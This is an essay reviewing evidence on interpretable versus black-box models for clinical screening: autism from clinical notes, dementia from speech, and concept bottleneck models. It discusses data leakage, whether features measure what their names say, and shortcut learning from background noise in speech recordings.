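Leroy, Bisht and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for autism detection using clinical notes*, compared two complete systems and found that the transparent one performed better. They used records of 800 children, 200 from a surveillance programme run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and 600 from a university's clinical records. Both systems used BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text.

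In the transparent system, BioBERT identifies sentences describing behaviours that match any of the seven criteria for autism in DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. A fixed rule then labels the child autistic if these sentences cover all three social criteria and at least two of the four for repetitive behaviour. In the black-box system, BioBERT labels each sentence "autism" or "not autism" directly, and the child's label depends on the share of "autism" sentences.

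With training data from both sources, the transparent system had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 98%. The black box had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 96% when a positive result required at least 80% of sentences to be labelled as autism. Lowering that cutoff to 60% raised its sensitivity to 98% but reduced its specificity to 89%.

The transparent system did this even though it found only 54% of the sentences that experts had matched to a criterion. A child's notes often describe the same kind of behaviour several times, and the rule needs only one example of each.

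However, the two systems were trained on different information. Experts had labelled more than 145,000 sentences for the transparent system, while the black box had only one label per child. It had to learn from sentences such as "In special preschool since age 3" without being told which ones described symptoms. In one experiment, after training on the university records and then the CDC records, it labelled every child autistic. A fairer comparison would give the black box the same expert labels and still have it classify each child from the whole record.

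The notes also partly reveal the diagnosis, because a clinician who suspects autism looks for the behaviours in the diagnostic manual and writes them down, often in similar words. The link is even closer in the CDC records, where the same person labelled both the sentences and the children using the DSM-5 criteria. The transparent system therefore partly reproduced the procedure that created its reference standard.

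Its accuracy shows that software can find a clinician's observations in a long record, which could save specialists time. That accuracy can't show how well either system would screen a child no specialist has observed yet.

### Dementia from speech

Early studies of speech and dementia were hard to compare because each team used its own recordings. The ADReSS challenge of 2020 gave every team the same data, with balanced groups of patients and healthy people. Balagopalan and colleagues used this data to compare hand-picked features with fine-tuned BERT, and BERT did better. But the test group had only 48 people, so a lead of two percentage points would mean only one more person classified correctly.

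Later results are mixed. In the PROCESS challenge, Sam Devahi and colleagues found that their named language features were better than Whisper's learned representation for classifying people as healthy, mildly impaired or demented, but worse for predicting scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination. Kang and colleagues' readable scores classified only four more people correctly than BERT did.

In *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, which has one of the more demanding designs, the learned representation did better on average than the readable features. The researchers used four collections of recordings in English and Mandarin, from 663 speakers in total. They trained on three collections and tested on the fourth, using each collection as the test set in turn. Every version used logistic regression, so only the inputs differed.

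A model using a learned representation of the transcript had an average AUC of 0.769. A model using all 70 named features reached 0.538, less than the 0.580 for a model given only the lengths of the transcript and recording. Many of the named features were positively associated with the condition in some collections and negatively in others, so using more of them didn't help.

A model with four named features, selected using only the training collections, did better than the learned representation, with an average AUC of 0.629. It was also steadier. Its AUC on its worst collection was 0.588, while the learned representation fell to 0.520, close to guessing. Averaging the two models' scores gave the best overall result, 0.785.

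*Acoustic Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease Detection from Spontaneous Speech* (2026) also favours learned representations. Its models estimated the probability that a speaker was healthy, mildly impaired or demented, and the researchers scored them by log loss:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to person $i$'s true group, and $N$ is the number of people. Lower scores are better, and giving each group a probability of one third scores 1.10. XGBoost scored 0.830 on named acoustic features such as loudness and pitch. A combination of two learned representations, one from a text model and one from Whisper, scored 0.658. This raised the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct group from about 44% to 52%.

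But the acoustic features contained no information about what people said. Combining XGBoost with a method based on weighted word counts lowered the log loss to 0.740, which closed about half the gap. So part of the learned representations' advantage came simply from having access to the words, and named features of language might have closed more of the gap.

How much accuracy a model loses by using only named features probably also depends on the task. A delayed-recall test is designed to produce a count of recalled items, so the count keeps most of the relevant information. A free description of a picture has no such obvious summary, so a list of named features is more likely to leave something out.

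### Weak baselines and leaked answers

A comparison can favour either kind of model if researchers put more effort into one than the other. A team that has invented a neural network may compare it with a hastily fitted logistic regression, and a team that prefers named features may use a pretrained network without adapting it. Kang and colleagues' BERT and Leroy and colleagues' black box could both have been stronger.

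Leakage, a different problem, occurs when a model gets information during training or testing that it wouldn't have in real use. In one kind, the inputs reveal the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Bin Tareaf and colleagues originally had two more features in their heart-attack data: whether the person had been diagnosed with angina or coronary heart disease, and whether they had had a chest CT scan. People often get these diagnoses and scans because of a heart attack. Including the two features raised the AUC of every model by about 0.05, to roughly 0.89, the figure many earlier studies had reported.

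In *Enhancing Psychologists' Understanding through Explainable Deep Learning Framework for ADHD Diagnosis*, Rehman, Lin and Heldal (2026) predicted a diagnosis of ADHD (attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder) partly from ratings of inattention and hyperactivity, the symptoms that define it. A single decision tree was 96% accurate and their deep network 99%, a difference of about four people in the test group. Almost any model will do well when the inputs nearly contain the diagnosis, so this result is weak evidence of how the two would compare on harder cases.

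SHAP ranked the symptom ratings as the network's most important features. The researchers took this as insight into the diagnosis, but the ranking is also a sign of the leak. Someone reading the decision tree could have spotted the leak too.

Another kind of leakage occurs when the same person appears in both the training and test data. This tends to favour learned representations, because their thousands of numbers can identify a voice or face in a way that a count of the animals someone names can't. If a network has learned that a certain voice belongs to a patient, it can label another recording of that voice correctly without detecting any illness.

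In *Digital Phenotyping for Adolescent Mental Health*, Kadirvelu, Bellido Bel and colleagues (2026) used two weeks of phone data from 103 teenagers and tested each teenager with a model trained only on the others. Across four outcomes, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.67 for insomnia to 0.77 for suicidal thoughts. In a separate group of 45, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.72. They compared their network with two other models, but both were black boxes, so the study doesn't show how accurate a readable model would have been.

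### A comparison that would settle the question

To separate any accuracy lost by relying on named features from any lost by using a readable model, researchers would need to build three tools from the same recordings. One would use the full recording with no restrictions, one would apply any type of model to named features, and one would apply a readable model to those same features. Specialists in each approach should build the tools, with the same training labels and the same time for tuning. The team building the readable model should try several methods, since no single one is reliably best.

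In a study comparing readable and black-box models, clinicians would diagnose every participant without seeing the recordings or the tools' results. The patients and healthy people would come from the same clinics, and the test group would come from clinics that had supplied no training data. The researchers would fix the cutoffs before testing and say in advance how large a difference they would still ignore, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues did.

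The test group would also have to be much larger than usual. Suppose two tools differ in accuracy by five percentage points, and exactly one tool is right for 15% of people. A study would need about 470 people in its test group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Kang and colleagues had 68 people in their test group, and PROCESS-2 has 400 in total, including those needed for training.

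If the unrestricted tool were clearly more accurate than the other two, and those two were equally accurate, the named features would be missing useful information. Researchers could look for it in the cases that only the unrestricted tool got right. If only the readable tool were less accurate, they could try a longer score or a different type of readable model. If all three were equally accurate, both of Rudin's proposed rules would favour the readable tool, and London's argument would give no reason to prefer the black box.

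## Whether readable features measure what their names say

A rule such as "flag anyone who recalls fewer than five words" is easy to follow. But a neural network often transcribes the words, and the rule doesn't show transcription errors. Even a perfect count might reflect something other than memory. A named feature can therefore be misleading either because the software extracts it incorrectly or because the test measures something else.

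### What a low recall score could mean

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how to investigate whether a test measures what its name says. It calls an attribute such as memory or anxiety a construct. Researchers cannot observe memory directly, so no single comparison can settle whether a test measures it. Instead, they predict what else should be true if it does, such as which groups should score lower and which other tests should give similar results, and then check those predictions. A failed prediction counts against the test, the theory behind it, or both.

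Suppose a woman recalls 4 of 16 words after ten minutes. She may have forgotten the rest, but she may also have misheard the list, lost concentration, known the language poorly or stopped trying. The delayed score alone can't distinguish these explanations, but the earlier trials of the Hong Kong word-list test can help. If she repeated 12 words straight after the third reading, she took them in and then forgot most of them. If she repeated only 5, she has forgotten just one since, and she probably had trouble hearing, attending to or learning the list.

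In 2009, the psychologists Milton Strauss and Gregory Smith warned against using one score to represent several different attributes, because people can then get the same score for different reasons. A MoCA total has this problem by design, since it adds up scores for memory, language, attention and other abilities.

*Primacy of theory* describes an objection to Cronbach and Meehl from Denny Borsboom and colleagues. They think a valid test must respond to an attribute that really exists, and that matching a theory's predictions is not enough. In screening, the two views often lead to the same conclusion. If a recall score tracked dementia mainly because patients heard the list badly, it would be a poor measure of memory on either view, even if it screened accurately.

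### How well software hears

Speech recognition can be very accurate. In *Towards a speech-based digital biomarker for cognitive impairment*, Heitz, Engler and Langer (2026) collected speech and cognitive test results from 1,003 older English speakers. In a sample of 40 picture descriptions, the automatic transcripts had a word error rate of 7.3%. Automatic scores for naming pictures and listing words agreed almost perfectly with human scores, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) above 0.97. The ICC is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than disagreement between measurements.

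Those recordings had little background noise, and the researchers hadn't recruited the speakers as patients. Whisper did far worse on delayed recall in the German study. Speech recognition is especially unreliable for people with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Technology‐Based Interventions in Aphasia Rehabilitation* describes their atypical and variable speech as a persistent challenge for recognition software. *SONIVA database* presents recordings of 571 patients and 103 other people describing pictures, collected for testing recognisers on such speech.

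Speech-recognition errors that are more common among patients can make a screening tool look better. Suppose a healthy man names 20 animals and a patient names 15. If the recogniser misses 5% of the healthy man's animals and 20% of the patient's, it will count 19 and 12. The gap grows from five animals to seven because the feature, still called "animals named", now also reflects how clearly each man speaks. A developer who looked only at the AUC would see an improvement.

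### Whether a person gets the same score twice

A feature also has to be repeatable. In *Digital remote assessment of speech acoustics in cognitively unimpaired adults*, participants recorded themselves on several days and repeated the process later. Intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) between the two rounds ranged from −0.06 to 0.97, depending on the feature, the task and the number of recordings averaged. From a single recording, only fundamental frequency (the pitch of the voice) reached 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability.

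Averaging helps. If one recording has reliability $r$, a standard formula predicts the reliability of the average of $k$ similar recordings:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

A feature with a reliability of 0.5 from one recording should reach 0.67 from two and 0.75 from three. In the study, most features were at least moderately reliable (0.50) after two recordings, but pause duration was not when people described the same picture again or talked about their day. This is a problem for dementia screening, where pauses are among the most widely used features, because a clinic that flagged people for long pauses in one recording might flag rather different people the next day.

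Features are less repeatable over longer intervals. In *Exploring Test-Retest Reliability and Longitudinal Stability of Digital Biomarkers for Parkinson Disease*, which analysed tests that people did on their phones, some voice and finger-tapping features were very repeatable. But between tests an hour apart and tests a month apart, average ICCs fell from 0.33 to 0.26 for voice and from 0.13 to 0.07 for walking. Part of the fall may be real change in the participants. Cronbach and Meehl point out that whether stable scores are encouraging depends on whether the theory predicts that the attribute is stable.

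A repeatable feature can also be useless. Pitch was the most reliable feature in the remote study, but a tool could measure it perfectly every week and still provide little information about anyone's memory.

### Codes computed from faces and movement

Psychiatrists and psychologists often rate behaviour that is harder to define than a recalled word. In *Interpretability by design using computer vision for behavioral sensing*, Frumosu, Lønfeldt and colleagues (2022) tried to automate seven such ratings using videos of diagnostic interviews with 37 people aged 8 to 17, of whom 25 had obsessive-compulsive disorder. They took two 30-second clips from each interview. Two trained professionals rated the clips from 1 to 5 on qualities such as anxiety and attention, and both rated 14 of the 74 clips. Software computed ratings of the same qualities from face tracking, expression recognition and body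 movement.

Frumosu and colleagues counted two ratings as agreeing if they were within one point. The professionals agreed with each other on 79% to 93% of clips for six of the codes and on 64% for gaze. The software came close to these rates for negative emotion, activity and anxiety, and did somewhat worse on attention and positive emotion. For gaze and vocalisation, it agreed with the professionals only 32% to 52% of the time.

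The software failed on vocalisation because it had no sound and its formula relied on how far the mouth was open. It scored parted lips as 50% and a dropped jaw as 100%, whereas the manual defines a high score as speaking often, at length and expressively. A child who sat listening with an open mouth would have scored as highly talkative. Gaze was hard for the software to score because the camera moved between interviews and the interviewer was often out of shot, and the professionals found it hard too.

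The formula for attention is more troubling because it did reasonably well. The software calculated anxiety as the average of body movement and the stronger of two facial expressions, fear and disgust. It then calculated attention as the average of "not moving" and "not anxious". Substituting one formula into the other gives

$$\text{attention} = 100 - \tfrac{3}{4}\,\text{movement} - \tfrac{1}{4}\max(\text{fear}, \text{disgust})$$

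where everything is a percentage. This is mostly a measure of sitting still. The manual's definition is about focusing on the interview, cooperating and giving relevant answers, none of which appears in the formula. A child who stared blankly at the wall would get full marks. None of the participants had clinical hyperactivity, and a formula like this would be especially risky for children who do.

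Agreement within one point is also a lenient standard on a five-point scale. Software that rated every clip 2 would agree with every human rating from 1 to 3. It could therefore match the experts without measuring anything on a code where most children score low, such as negative emotion in a calm interview. Both clips also came from the same interview, so the study can't show whether a child would get similar codes on another day.

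The study's strength is that its formulas are public, so anyone can see that "vocalisation" measures mouth movement. If a trained network replaced the formula, the feature could still measure mouth movement under the same label, and readers might not be able to tell.

### Predicting a diagnosis without measuring the ability

A difference between patients and healthy people on a feature is weak evidence that the feature measures what its name says, though developers often defend features this way. Heitz and colleagues' results show why. They trained models to predict scores for four cognitive abilities, taken from standard tests, using two picture descriptions plus basic information such as age and education. They measured success by $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain. The last column of the table shows the gap between Alzheimer's patients and healthy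 people, in standard deviations of the predicted score, when the researchers applied the same models to a separate set of recordings.

| Predicted ability | $R^2$ without speech | $R^2$ with speech | Gap between patients and healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Executive function | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Processing speed | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Memory | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

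Even the best result, an $R^2$ of 0.27, means that the typical error is only about 15% smaller than it would be if everyone were predicted to have the average score. The predicted memory score barely tracks memory, and in a held-out group of 197 people, adding speech to basic information did not improve the predictions. Yet the predicted score separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people by a respectable 0.60. The memory model relied on much the same speech features as the language model, so it had probably picked up general signs of illness. Heitz and colleagues warn against treating the four gaps as measures of how much the disease affects each ability.

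A screening report that displayed "memory: low" on this basis could be right about the diagnosis yet contain almost no information about the patient's memory.

In autism screening, too, a model's output can correlate with a named behaviour that the model didn't detect. Natraj, Kojovic and colleagues, in *Video-Audio Neural Network Ensemble For Comprehensive Screening Of Autism Spectrum Disorder*, trained one network on children's body positions and another on the soundtrack of the same assessments. They checked which of the assessors' 27 ratings best predicted each network's confidence. For the audio network, the top ratings included showing objects, pointing and unusual hand movements. The researchers took this as a sign that their networks had captured recognised features of autism. But a microphone can't pick up a child pointing. The soundtrack also contained the voices of the parents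 and the psychologist, and the most likely explanation is that children who rarely point also sound different, or have different conversations with adults.

### Validating measures before building a classifier

Visar Berisha and Julie Liss, who study speech at Arizona State University, want developers to settle such questions before they train a classifier. In *Responsible development of clinical speech AI* (2024), Berisha and Liss argue that most speech tools feed hundreds or thousands of unvalidated features into a model with too few patients to learn from. They recommend a small number of measures, each tested on its own, and adopt a framework with three stages. For pause length, the stages would be:

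1. Verification: does the phone or microphone record speech and silence faithfully?
2. Analytical validation: do the pauses that the software measures match those a careful listener would mark?
3. Clinical validation: is pause length related to a diagnosis or to an accepted clinical scale?

An ordinary accuracy study goes straight to the third stage. The second stage is hard to carry out for a learned representation, because there is nothing to compare its numbers with.

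Berisha and Liss also rank conditions by how directly they affect speech. A cleft palate changes the sound itself, and a doctor can see it. Parkinson's disease disrupts the nerve signals that control speech. Alzheimer's disease affects how people find and order words. Depression affects speech least directly, through thought and mood. The less direct the effect, the more other causes, such as tiredness or anxiety, could produce the same speech. The diagnoses used to train classifiers also tend to be less certain. Berisha and Liss therefore doubt that classifiers will ever diagnose depression very accurately from speech alone.

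*A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development* (2024), which they wrote with several colleagues, is the fullest later version of the programme. It reserves the word "measure" for a quantity with evidence of reliability and validity, and calls everything else a feature. It recommends using only measures in the classifier and keeping the classifier simple. The tutorial cites a study of popular speech-analysis software in which most features weren't repeatable enough for clinical decisions. It also describes a "coherence" score for schizophrenia that had separated patients from healthy people well. Other researchers later found that the score was more closely related to sentence length and speakers' backgrounds than to disordered thought.

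Few speech measures have come close to this standard. The DiMe Society, a professional body for digital medicine, concluded that none had been through all three stages comprehensively. One of the better candidates is turn latency, the time a person takes to start answering. ISCTM's *Vocal Biomarker WG*, a set of slides from a society for clinical-trial researchers, reports that turn latency correlates with standard depression scales, changes when symptoms change and is highly consistent within a test. Only five clinical trials had provided data on it.

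The programme rules out searching for signs that nobody has named. Berisha and Liss accept this limitation for now and expect less restricted methods to become useful as datasets grow. Their prediction that validated measures will generalise better is plausible but still a hypothesis.

Human ratings are also an unreliable reference. Cronbach and Meehl use the thermometer to show how a measure can become more trusted than the judgement it was first checked against. People first trusted it because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt, and later trusted it over touch because its readings were more consistent and fitted better with other physical laws. A computed gaze score could come to be trusted over human raters in the same way, but it would first need similar evidence.

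### Models that must decide through named concepts

Some developers try to build readable features into a neural network. In a concept bottleneck model, one network turns the raw input into values for a list of named concepts, and a second model makes the decision from those values alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) applied this method to knee X-rays, using concepts such as bone spurs to predict the severity of arthritis. The models were about as accurate as ordinary networks. A doctor who disagreed about a bone spur could correct its value and see the prediction change.

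For dementia, the concepts might be "poor recall" and "long pauses". The first network usually outputs a probability for each concept, and that probability can carry information beyond whether the concept is present. This extra information is called leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes between a representation that contains everything about a concept and one that contains nothing else. Standard training encourages the first but does not enforce the second.

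Here is an invented example with 100 people, half of them patients. The only concept is "poor recall".

| Group | People | Recall is really poor | Network's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 40 | Yes | 0.9 |
| Healthy | 10 | Yes | 0.7 |
| Patients | 10 | No | 0.3 |
| Healthy | 40 | No | 0.1 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the network classifies everyone's recall correctly, so a test of that concept would find no errors. If the second model were given only whether each person's recall was actually poor, it could classify 80 of the 100 people correctly. But a short decision tree using the network's values, which flags people at 0.9 and 0.3 and clears the rest, classifies all 100 correctly. The size of the number therefore also encodes something other than recall, perhaps how old the person sounds. A clinician would see ten patients flagged with a recall value of 0.3, even though that value should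 mean their recall is probably fine.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, base their measure of leakage on mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $C$ is the true concept, $\hat C$ the network's value and $Y$ the diagnosis, there is leakage when

$$I(\hat C; Y) > I(C; Y)$$

In the example, the true answer about recall provides 0.28 bits of information about the diagnosis, while the network's value provides a full bit, enough to determine the diagnosis. Parisini and colleagues also measure leakage between concepts, as when a value for pauses provides extra information about recall. Lin suggests that language models rate eight symptoms from one overall impression, which would be a similar fault.

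### How easily it happens

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, produced leakage from irrelevant concepts. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained a network to estimate whether each remaining image showed a four or a five, so the correct answer was always no. A second network then used these estimates to decide whether the digit was odd or even, and was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The first network had not been trained to help with that task, but its estimates varied slightly with the shape of the digit.

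Leaving out an important concept makes leakage worse. In another experiment, the right answer depended on three concepts, but the researchers gave the model only two. A network given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875. The concept model reached 0.999 because its values for the two concepts also carried information about the third. Adding an unlabelled slot for the missing concept didn't reliably fix this. Screening tools probably have the same problem, since no short list of behaviours covers everything relevant to dementia.

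One remedy is to round each value to yes or no before the decision. In the example above, this removes the leak and brings accuracy back to 80%. Parisini and colleagues consider a model free of leakage if it uses rounded concepts and its two parts were trained separately. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident because they found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts could carry a surprising amount of information about an image. Kang and colleagues' word-recall scores are safer than most because a whole number from 0 to 16 can hold little hidden information compared with a rating between 0 and 1 with several decimal places.

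A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one scored almost zero because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. The concepts therefore didn't explain its predictions.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is worth having. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will be less accurate, and those concepts couldn't fully explain the right answer anyway. He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when an expert corrects a concept, and he proposes a way to train such models. This is a reasonable goal for a tool that assists a doctor, but it is less suitable for a decision that a patient may want to dispute, because the patient can check only the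 concepts, and the decision also depends on other information.

### Checks on a feature's name

For a feature called "words recalled", the following checks would do most of the work:

- Have people score the same recordings, and compare the software's errors among patients with its errors among healthy people.
- Repeat the test within days, before the person's condition is likely to have changed.
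- Change one thing on purpose. If playing the list louder raises a man's score from four words to eight, the first score largely reflected his hearing. Cronbach and Meehl consider this kind of retest more powerful than simply waiting and testing again.
- Watch people do the task. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a mathematics test on which students often failed because they had misread the question.
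- Replace the software's value with the true one and rerun the decision. In the leakage example, accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, and a tool that gets worse when given the truth must have been using something else. Parisini and colleagues regard corrections like this as the only robust test of whether a concept model is interpretable.

Comparing a score with other tests can put rough limits on how much of it reflects the ability it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl do this by squaring the correlations. If a recall score correlates at 0.40 with a hearing test, at least 16% of its reliable variation has nothing to do with memory. If it also correlates at 0.60 with a different memory test, at least 36% can tentatively be attributed to memory. Memory's share would then be between 36% and 84%. The calculation assumes that memory and hearing are unrelated. This is doubtful in older people because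 both tend to decline with age, so a researcher would first need to compare people of similar ages.

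## Whether readable features prevent shortcuts

A feature can accurately measure what it is named for and still predict a diagnosis for the wrong reason, such as a difference in schooling between the patients and the healthy volunteers. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with the condition. Rudin expects people to notice shortcuts when they can read the model. The best evidence that they do comes from research on pneumonia, but studies of speech recordings show that classifiers built on named features can also rely on shortcuts.

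### A rule that doctors could question

London and the critics of black boxes disagree about a pneumonia case from a large research project in the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project's researchers trained several kinds of model to help hospitals admit patients at high risk of dying and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program that learned readable rules produced the strange rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

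The project's doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that they thought the pattern was probably real, because people with asthma notice breathing trouble early, reach hospital sooner and get more intensive care.

The researchers never saw the asthma pattern in the neural network, but inferred that it must have learned the same thing from the same kind of data. They could fix the asthma problem, for example by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women also got better care, and the network would recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

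Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalised additive model, with a curve for each feature and terms for a few pairs of features, to 14,199 of the patients. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly above the 0.849 of the best black box they tried. The asthma pattern was easy to see in the model. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern the original project had missed. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier and better care.

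An expert can repair such a model by removing a term or redrawing its curve. Caruana warns that deleting the variable from the data doesn't solve the problem, presumably because the model would then capture part of its effect through related features, such as wheezing. The repair also takes judgement, because most of the asthmatic patients were treated quickly and the data can't show how high their risk would have been without quick treatment.

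Reading the model worked here because doctors already knew that asthma should raise the risk. Other parts of the model were harder to judge. The predicted risk jumped at about age 67 and again at about 86, and Caruana and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reflected retirement, a change in how doctors treat very old patients, or chance. Larger models are also harder to read. Their second model, for hospital readmission, had more than 4,000 terms, so they showed only the six that added most to the risk for each of three patients.

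### Diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from silence

The Pitt corpus, the largest public collection of recordings for research on detecting Alzheimer's disease, includes patients and healthy people describing the Cookie Theft picture. Liu, Feng and colleagues became suspicious because a network was far more accurate on these recordings than on similar ones from elsewhere (*Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, 2024). The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.

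They used the timings in the transcripts to cut each recording into the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and silence. They joined the silent stretches together and used up to 35 seconds. They did not give the network the lengths of the pauses, which might have been a real sign of illness. They trained wav2vec 2.0 on each kind of input, and did the same with Mandarin recordings of the same task. The table gives the percentage of recordings classified correctly.

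| Input | Pitt, original | Pitt, noise removed | Mandarin, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 97.2 | 82.0 | 81.0 |
| Participant's speech | 90.3 | 77.4 | 73.5 |
| Silence | 98.9 | 63.1 | 57.3 |

Given only silence, the network misclassified about three of 260 recordings. In another experiment, a network trained on participants' speech used the interviewer's voice to classify participants as patients or non-patients with 83.1% accuracy. Liu and colleagues attribute this to background noise and other differences in recording conditions.

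They repeated the silence test with ComParE 2016, a standard set of 6,373 designed acoustic features. Each feature is a statistic with a known formula, such as average loudness. The best of four classifiers using these features was right 87.6% of the time on the Pitt silences, and the other three were right at least 80% of the time. On the Mandarin silences, all four performed close to chance. Classifiers could exploit the noise more fully with the neural representation, but using designed features did not prevent the shortcut.

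Noise removal and volume adjustment lowered the result for whole Pitt recordings from 97.2% to about the Mandarin level. The same processing barely changed the Mandarin result (80.7%), so it probably hadn't destroyed useful information about speech. Much of the original Pitt result must therefore have come from the recording conditions.

In an earlier study, *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022) found the same problem in recordings of people with dysarthria, a disorder of the muscle control needed for speech. They tested seven methods on two collections. In UA-Speech, which has 28 speakers, a classifier using 48 designed features was 81% accurate on speech and 100% accurate on the stretches without speech. The patients' recordings were noisier than the controls', with an average signal-to-noise ratio 11 decibels lower.

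The method least affected by the noise used wav2vec 2.0 without retraining it on patients. But it was only 55% to 58% accurate on speech and non-speech alike, so it avoided the shortcut partly because it classified both poorly. When Schu and colleagues retrained it on UA-Speech, it reached 95% accuracy on speech and 98% on non-speech.

### Silence in five speech datasets

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, looked for the same effect in five speech datasets, including TORGO, the other collection that Schu and colleagues tested. Four have diagnostic labels: DAIC-WOZ for depression, TORGO for dysarthria, and Neurovoz and MDVR-KCL for Parkinson's disease. The fifth, UCLASS, contains only people who stutter, so the classifier had to identify where each recording was made.

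They used the same type of classifier throughout and compared three sets of inputs: ComParE, eGeMAPS (a smaller designed set of 88 features), and wav2vec 2.0. The table gives weighted F1, which is the average of the two groups' F1 scores, weighted by group size.

| Dataset | Features | Full audio | Silence | Full audio, noise removed | Silence, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | eGeMAPS | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
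| TORGO | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | eGeMAPS | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| DAIC-WOZ | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Neurovoz | eGeMAPS | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Neurovoz | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | eGeMAPS | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| MDVR-KCL | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| UCLASS (recording site) | eGeMAPS | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
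| UCLASS (recording site) | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

With ComParE included, silence matched or beat full audio in eight of the 15 combinations of dataset and features. Five of those eight used designed features. The UCLASS result shows most directly that both kinds of input carry information about the room or equipment.

The evidence is weaker for some of the illnesses. In the two Parkinson's datasets, full audio scored higher than silence every time, though sometimes by only 0.01. In the depression data, about three quarters of participants were not depressed, so a program that labelled everyone as not depressed would score about 0.66, as high as eGeMAPS did on silence. The test sets were also small. Jouaiti and Ma held out about a fifth of the speakers, which is three people in TORGO and about seven in MDVR-KCL.

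Removing noise lowered the score for silence in 11 of the 15 combinations, but with ComParE features it raised the MDVR-KCL score from 0.52 to 0.87. A developer who cleans the audio would therefore need to repeat the silence test to check whether cleaning removed the shortcut.

Named features helped Jouaiti and Ma identify a possible shortcut. They used Shapley values, the quantities behind SHAP, to see which eGeMAPS features mattered most in TORGO, and found that loudness ranked highest. Loudness depends on the microphone and the speaker's distance from it, but dysarthria also affects how loudly people speak, so a clinician reading the list could easily have approved of it. When the researchers adjusted all the recordings to the same average volume, other features became more important, and the score on silence was still 0.92.

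### What scored answers can carry instead

An acoustic feature such as loudness describes everything the microphone picks up, including the room. Scoring the answers instead, for example by counting the words recalled, has the advantage that background noise affects the score only if it causes transcription errors. However, the answers depend on much more than illness.

Schooling is the clearest example. *The Montreal Cognitive Assessment at the Framingham Heart Study* (Muller, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports MoCA scores for 2,637 people judged cognitively healthy. Among those in their sixties, people who had not gone beyond high school averaged 22.29 and college graduates 24.61. The gap remained even after examiners added the usual extra point for people with 12 years of schooling or less.

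Suppose a researcher recruits 100 people in their sixties from a clinic and 100 volunteers, none of whom has cognitive impairment. In the clinic group, 80 people stopped at high school and 20 have degrees. Among the volunteers, 20 stopped at high school and 80 have degrees. The table shows how many people in each group would be flagged by a rule that flags scores of 23 or less, if scores at each level of schooling follow a bell curve with the averages and spreads in the Framingham data.

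| Schooling | Clinic group, flagged | Volunteers, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 51 of 80 | 13 of 20 |
| College degree | 7 of 20 | 28 of 80 |
| Total | 58 of 100 | 41 of 100 |

The difference in how often the rule flags the two groups comes entirely from recruitment. Among people with the same schooling, it flags the same share of both groups, apart from rounding. But the overall difference would be statistically significant on a standard test ($p \approx 0.02$), so the rule appears to detect something about the clinic group. An auditor could read the rule and rescore every test by hand without finding a mistake.

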